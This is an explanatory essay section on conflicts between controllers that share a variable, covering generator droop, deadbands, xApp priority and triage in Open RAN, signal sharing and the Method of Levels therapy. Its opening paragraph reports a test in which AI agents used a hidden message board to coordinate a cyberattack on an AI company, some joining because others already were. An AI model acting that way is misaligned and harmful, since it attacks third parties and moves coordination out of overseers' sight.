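Training agents to cooperate more readily could make fights over a shared system rare, but an agent that easily gives up its own task for a group's would also be easier for other agents to recruit. Anderson describes a test in which OpenAI's agents should have been working independently but used a hidden message board to coordinate a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI company. Some continued partly because other agents were already taking part.

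## How such conflicts are ended or prevented

All the generators on a power grid act on one frequency, so engineers had to make many controllers share a variable long before software agents existed. Their main remedy is to lower the controllers' gain. Other remedies change the reference values, determine which controller's commands take effect, or let the controllers exchange signals. Each remedy has drawbacks and fails in some conditions.

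### Lowering the gain

A generator that runs alone, such as an emergency generator, can use an isochronous governor, a speed controller with integral action that always brings the frequency back to exactly 60 Hz. Birchfield (2025), in *Turbine-Governors and Power-Frequency Control*, explains that two of these governors can't share a load because their settings are never exactly equal.

If two 100 MW units have frequency settings of 60.05 and 59.95 Hz, the 0.1 Hz difference determines which one supplies most of the power. When customers need 120 MW, the first unit runs at its 100 MW limit, the second supplies the remaining 20 MW, and the frequency settles at 59.95 Hz. If demand falls to 80 MW, the second unit drops to zero and the first supplies everything at 60.05 Hz.

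The cure is *droop*, a rule that lets the frequency sag as a generator's output rises. With a droop of 5%, the frequency falls by 5% of 60 Hz, or 3 Hz, between no output and full output. For a 100 MW unit that is 0.03 Hz per megawatt. If P1 and P2 are the two outputs in megawatts, and a1 and a2 are the frequencies at which each unit would run with no load, then

f = a1 − 0.03·P1

f = a2 − 0.03·P2

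Both units turn at the same frequency f, so subtracting one equation from the other gives P1 − P2 = (a1 − a2)/0.03. If their settings differ by 0.1 Hz, their loads differ by only 3.3 MW. When customers need 100 MW, the unit with the higher setting supplies 51.7 MW and the other supplies 48.3 MW, and these loads stay steady.

Droop turns an integral controller into a proportional one, here with a gain of about 33 MW per hertz. As is usual with proportional control, this leaves a lasting error. If demand rises by 10 MW, each unit supplies 5 MW more and the frequency drops by 0.15 Hz. A smaller droop reduces this error but makes the units more sensitive to the difference between their settings.

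| Droop of both units | Difference in output with settings 0.1 Hz apart | Fall in frequency when demand rises by 10 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3 MW | 0.15 Hz |
| 1% | 16.7 MW | 0.03 Hz |
| 0.2% | 83.3 MW | 0.006 Hz |

Real grids have many more generators to share a change in demand. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, reports in *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021) that the sudden loss of 1,000 MW lowers the frequency of the eastern grid by only about 0.05 Hz. Because each unit's droop is a percentage of its own capacity, larger units take a larger share of the change. In one of Birchfield's examples, a generator supplying 85 MW goes offline, leaving two others with 5% droop, one twice the size of the other. The larger one picks up about 57 MW and the smaller one 28 MW, and the frequency settles at 59.66 Hz.

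A small grid can avoid the lasting error by giving one unit an isochronous governor and the rest droop governors. SIU's lecture slides *Active Power Division Between Alternators* (2016) note that the isochronous unit then takes every change in load. The arrangement works until that unit reaches its limit.

Larger grids remove the error with a slower controller. *Primary Frequency Response and Control of Power System Frequency* (Undrill, 2018) describes three layers of control. The governor responds first. A secondary controller at the power plant changes the governor's reference value, and a balancing controller for the wider grid sends set points to the plants. In the two-unit example, raising both settings by 0.15 Hz after the rise in demand brings the frequency back to 60 Hz without changing how the units share the load. Governors act within seconds, while the slower correction can take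 5 to 15 minutes or more, according to NERC's *Primary Frequency Control* (2023).

A continental grid has many organisations balancing their own areas, and they would come into conflict if each used integral action on the frequency alone. Each instead corrects a combination of two errors, the difference between actual and scheduled power flow across its borders and the error in frequency. If every area brings this combined error to zero, the frequency error must also be zero, because one area's excess outflow is another's excess inflow and the flow errors add up to zero across the grid. The areas can all meet their goals because each controls a different combination of variables. Neighbours also agree to read the same meter on the lines that join them, so their flow measurements can't differ.

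### Setting the reference values apart

A heater set to 20 °C and a cooler set to 25 °C don't conflict, because at most one of them runs at any temperature. However, neither controls the temperature between those values. The gap also has to be wide enough to allow for errors. With settings of 20 and 21 °C, a heater whose sensor reads 0.6 °C low runs until the room reaches 20.6 °C, and a cooler whose sensor reads 0.6 °C high starts at 20.4 °C, so both run between 20.4 and 20.6 °C. If the gap is narrow, overshoot can also carry the room across it, so that the two units run in turn.

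Many governors have a similar gap built in, called a deadband. NERC recommends that governors in the eastern and western grids have a deadband of no more than 0.036 Hz on either side of their setting. Two governors with settings 0.05 Hz apart and deadbands of that size would both accept any frequency within a band 0.022 Hz wide, even though their settings differ.

Separating the controllers' settings works most simply when each controller can push in only one direction. If both can push either way, moving their settings further apart increases the conflict, unless one controller soon reaches its limit, as in the simulation by Forsman and colleagues. Separation also fails if people each want an exact value. For example, a rule that allows any temperature up to 25 °C doesn't help someone who wants the office at 20 °C.

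### Giving one controller priority

If the goals must stay incompatible, a rule can decide which system's commands take effect. *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested such a rule on a real radio network with one base station and three phones. Two xApps, the small control programs used in Open RAN, each recalculated every ten seconds how to divide the base station's capacity between two groups of users. One favoured a priority group, and the other always divided the capacity equally.

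Each run began with one phone in each group. Both programs' formulas gave each group half the capacity, so the programs did not conflict. After a minute, a third phone joined the priority group. The first program's formula then gave that group 58% of the capacity, while the second's still gave it 50%, so the programs came into conflict even though nobody had changed their rules.

Sultana and colleagues made ten runs without a priority rule and ten in which a gatekeeper rejected the second program's commands whenever they conflicted with the first's. The rule cut the average variability of the phones' download speeds by 78%, from a standard deviation of 2.96 megabits per second to 0.65. Average speed was 14.2 megabits per second without the rule and 15.1 with it, but this difference was small compared with the spread between runs. In one run without the rule, the speed of the phone outside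 the priority group swung between about 10 and 24 megabits per second, although its group's share moved only between 42% and 50%. The repeated switching may therefore have caused harm beyond the effect of the changing share.

Stability did improve, but the test doesn't show that the gatekeeper was needed. Once the third phone joined, the second program's commands never took effect, so switching that program off should have worked just as well. The researchers also didn't measure how much the rule harmed the overruled goal of equal division. Priority is more useful when the lower-ranked controller can still act some of the time, as when an autopilot flies the aircraft until the pilot pushes hard on the control wheel.

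A priority rule fails when the favoured controller is wrong, and a gatekeeper can enforce the rule only on conflicts it detects. The gatekeeper in this test checked for two programs setting the same parameter. It would miss programs that interfere with each other through different parameters, a problem that Sultana and colleagues left for later work.

A gatekeeper can also choose a compromise. Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, considered two programs that set the power of one transmitter, one to save energy and the other to improve coverage and download speeds. They argue against always favoring one program or always using the same compromise, because the best setting depends on network conditions and how much the operator values saving energy. Their method tests different blends of the two requests on a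 digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the network, and applies the most promising one. If the twin's recent predictions have been too inaccurate, the method returns to the best setting it has observed on the live network.

In simulations, the method's shortfall from the best possible result was about a tenth of that of an earlier method that always relied on its twin. When the twin had drifted badly, the fallback cut the shortfall by about 95%. The method needs time to calibrate, and it assumes that the best setting doesn't change much while it is learning. The operator must also first decide how much speed is worth how much energy, because the two programs conflict over that tradeoff.

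### Intervening only when it is worth it

Settling a conflict takes computing time and signalling, and it can disrupt control loops that were working. Some conflicts end on their own. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, October 2026) proposes a controller that triages conflicts, choosing whether to tolerate each one, defer the decision, or settle it.

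The controller first estimates the harm of doing nothing from how incompatible the two programs usually are, how far the network's performance has fallen, how long the fall has lasted and how much of the network it affects. It then estimates the benefits and drawbacks of six ways to intervene, which range from blocking a command to calculating a compromise. If the best option's benefits clearly outweigh its drawbacks and the estimate is fairly certain, the controller uses it. If the drawbacks clearly outweigh the benefits, the controller lets the conflict continue. Otherwise it waits and checks again, but it must intervene after two delays.

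The researchers simulated four programs in 30 runs, with an average of 118 conflicts per run. The controller deferred 66.8% of them, settled 19.8% and tolerated 13.4%. They then compared its estimated net benefit with that of simpler rules:

| Rule | Interventions per run | Net benefit per intervention | Net benefit per conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always intervene | 118.3 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Intervene if benefit exceeds cost | 53.0 | 0.103 | 0.047 |
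| Tolerate, defer or settle | 23.4 | 0.132 | 0.027 |

Wadud and colleagues emphasise that the triage rule has 3.9 times the net benefit per intervention of always intervening, but it has the lowest net benefit per conflict of the three rules. These figures already subtract the cost of intervening, so an operator who trusted them should prefer the rule in the middle row, though it ignores how uncertain each estimate is. Nearly half of the triage controller's interventions happened only because it had run out of delays, and those were worth about a fifth as much as the others.

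All of these benefits are the model's estimates. The researchers didn't simulate what happened to the network after each decision, so the study can't show whether waiting helped.

In November, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) did simulate the consequences in their next study, *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, which modelled 13 base stations and 117 user devices. A coverage program requested more transmitter power while an energy-saving program requested less. The operator wanted the weakest signal to stay above −95 dBm (values closer to zero mean a stronger signal).

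For each conflict, the controller predicts the signal half a second ahead and adds a margin of error of 3.36 decibels, which covered 95% of its past mistakes. If one program asks for 1 decibel more and the other for 1 less, the requests cancel and the predicted signal equals the current one. The controller then acts as follows:

- At −91.64 dBm or above, even a bad error would leave the signal strong enough, so it allows both requests.
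- Below −98.36 dBm, even a lucky error would leave the signal too weak, so it intervenes and limits the power cut.
- Between those values it defers, for at most two half-second cycles.

An intervention allows as much of the power cut as the margin of error permits. For example, at −92.5 dBm, a cell that has used up its delays may make 14% of the cut.

The study compared the new controller with a fixed priority rule that always overruled the energy-saving program. In one selected run with 400 conflicts, the new controller intervened fully in 280, deferred 101 and tolerated 19. The study's reported 30% reduction in unnecessary interventions counts only the 280 full interventions. But when the controller defers a conflict, it still holds back the power cut while letting the coverage program's increase go ahead. If deferrals count as interventions, the reduction is only 4.75%.

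The network's performance is better evidence for the method. Over 20 runs with new random conditions, it compared with the alternatives as follows:

| Rule | Download speed, megabits per second | Energy, joules | Decisions with too weak a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68.4 | 4,513 | 92.8% |
| Fixed priority | 76.8 | 4,426 | 78.5% |
| Tolerate, defer or settle | 80.2 | 4,396 | 58.2% |

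The controller improved all three measures, although the signal was still too weak in more than half of cases. Surprisingly, it beat fixed priority on signal strength, even though fixed priority blocked every conflicting power cut and the new controller let some through. The study doesn't isolate the reason. None of the conflicts the controller allowed led to a signal that was too weak, but it allowed fewer than one in twenty. The simulation also covers only one pair of programs, and its simple predictor might be less accurate in a dense city.

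### Sharing signals

Generators can hold an exact frequency and still share a load if their controllers communicate. *Isochronous Load Sharing Principles for an Islanded System* (Ravikumar, Bosley and colleagues, 2017) describes a natural-gas plant with eight generators and no connection to the wider grid. The generators' controllers exchange measurements over a common network and adjust the governors' speed settings so that the generators together hold 60 Hz and each supplies power in proportion to its size.

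The two-controller model shows why this helps. Integral controllers with reference values of 10 and −10, and k at 1, each add 10 units of effort a second without end. Suppose that each also moves its output towards the other's:

rate of change of u1 = (10 − v) − (u1 − u2)

rate of change of u2 = (−10 − v) − (u2 − u1)

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the gap between the outputs changes at a rate of 20 − 2(u1 − u2), so it stops growing at 10. With no disturbance, v still settles at 0, but the outputs stop at 5 and −5. If the controllers weighted the difference between their outputs ten times as heavily, the outputs would stop at 0.5 and −0.5.

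In a power grid, this kind of averaging restores the steady state that integral controllers with unequal sensor biases lack, but it needs two-way links between generators, which are costly to add. Dörfler and Grammatico propose a design that needs less communication. A central site collects frequency readings from across the grid, averages them, applies integral action to the average and broadcasts one signal. Each generator responds to that signal according to its own costs. Only one controller integrates the error, so no other integral controller can counteract it. The grid then depends on the central site, a weakness shared by the existing industrial standard, which often relies on a single frequency measurement.

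The conflict can return if a controller loses its network connection. Ravikumar and colleagues connected the plant's real controllers to a simulator, then cut one steam generator's controller off from the network and shut down another generator at the same time. The outputs of the two steam generators drifted apart. When the engineers restored the connection, the two units shared the load again. The plant's designers gave each controller a second network connection to make such a break less likely.

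Sharing signals also lets a party send false ones. In an example by Dörfler and Grammatico, generators report their costs to their neighbours so that the cheapest can do more of the work. If one generator reports a cost of zero and ignores the other generators' reports, it ends up correcting the whole imbalance and collecting all the payment. The frequency still returns to normal, so it doesn't reveal the false report. Under their broadcast design, a generator doesn't have to report its costs, so it can't cheat this way.

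Averaging suits controllers that share a goal and differ only in what they measure. When the goals themselves differ, each side can shift the average by exaggerating its request. If two people agree to set the thermostat to the average of the temperatures they ask for, the one who wants 24 °C can ask for 28 to offset the other's 20. The other can then ask for 12 to bring the average back to 20, so their requests escalate even though the thermostat works perfectly.

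### Changing the goals from above

Powers argued that the solution to a conflict has to come from the higher controllers that set the incompatible reference values, or from a trial-and-error process that reorganises them. The conflicting controllers can't change their own reference values, so practice at their level only makes them better at opposing each other.

The psychologist Timothy Carey and others built a talking therapy, the Method of Levels, on this argument. The client chooses a problem to discuss, and the therapist asks detailed questions about it while watching for signs of a passing thought, such as a pause or a sudden smile. The therapist then asks about that thought, since it may reveal a higher goal behind the problem. In theory, trial-and-error change follows a person's attention, so attending to the higher goals gives the client a chance to reconcile them. With the woman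 who wanted both to be thin and to be her own boss, a therapist would try to move the conversation from eating to why her friends' reminders felt like domination.

The evidence from trials is thin. *Method of levels therapy for first-episode psychosis* (Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of 36 people, randomly assigned to usual care with or without the therapy. The trial was meant to test whether a larger one would be practical, and it was too small to show whether the therapy works. *Manage Your Life Online* (Bird and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of a computer program that asks questions modelled on the therapy. The 213 volunteers were randomly assigned to use either this program or ELIZA, a much older program that imitates a therapist but isn't based on a theory of conflict. Distress fell by about the same amount in both groups, although people found the newer program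 more helpful. The study had no untreated group, so the improvement could have come from talking about a problem or just from time passing.

The engineering remedies are a stronger test of Powers's argument because their effects are easier to trace. They count against the claim that the goals have to change. With droop, two generators can share a load while their settings stay 0.1 Hz apart, and a priority rule leaves both programs' goals unchanged. These remedies better fit the narrower claim that the change has to come from outside the conflicting controllers, since an engineer chose the droop and a network operator decided which program should take priority.

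Even the narrower claim has exceptions. A conflict can end without a higher-level controller intervening when one controller reaches its limit or runs out of power, though that controller's error remains. Two people can also ease off in steps while both keep their goals. Powers could reply that a higher-level controller inside each person caused the easing. That may be right, but if every voluntary change is attributed to a higher level, no observation of people settling a dispute could contradict the argument.

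The argument also assumes that a higher level has influence over both sides. This is plausible within one person, and true of two programs that belong to one network operator. Two companies or two states may have no such authority over them, in which case they have to create one or rely on remedies they can apply themselves.

A supervisory controller can cause a conflict as well as end one. Many power plants have a load controller that supervises the governor and holds the plant's output at a target. Suppose a 100 MW unit with 5% droop is producing 60 MW when the grid's frequency falls 0.1 Hz below normal. Ignoring the deadband, the governor raises the output to 63.3 MW to support the grid. The load controller detects that the output is 3.3 MW above its target and lowers the governor's reference value until the output returns to 60 MW. NERC lists this as one reason generators fail to sustain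 their response after a large loss of supply. It recommends making the load controller's target rise when the frequency falls. In this example, the target would rise to 63.3 MW, so the load controller would no longer reverse the governor's increase.
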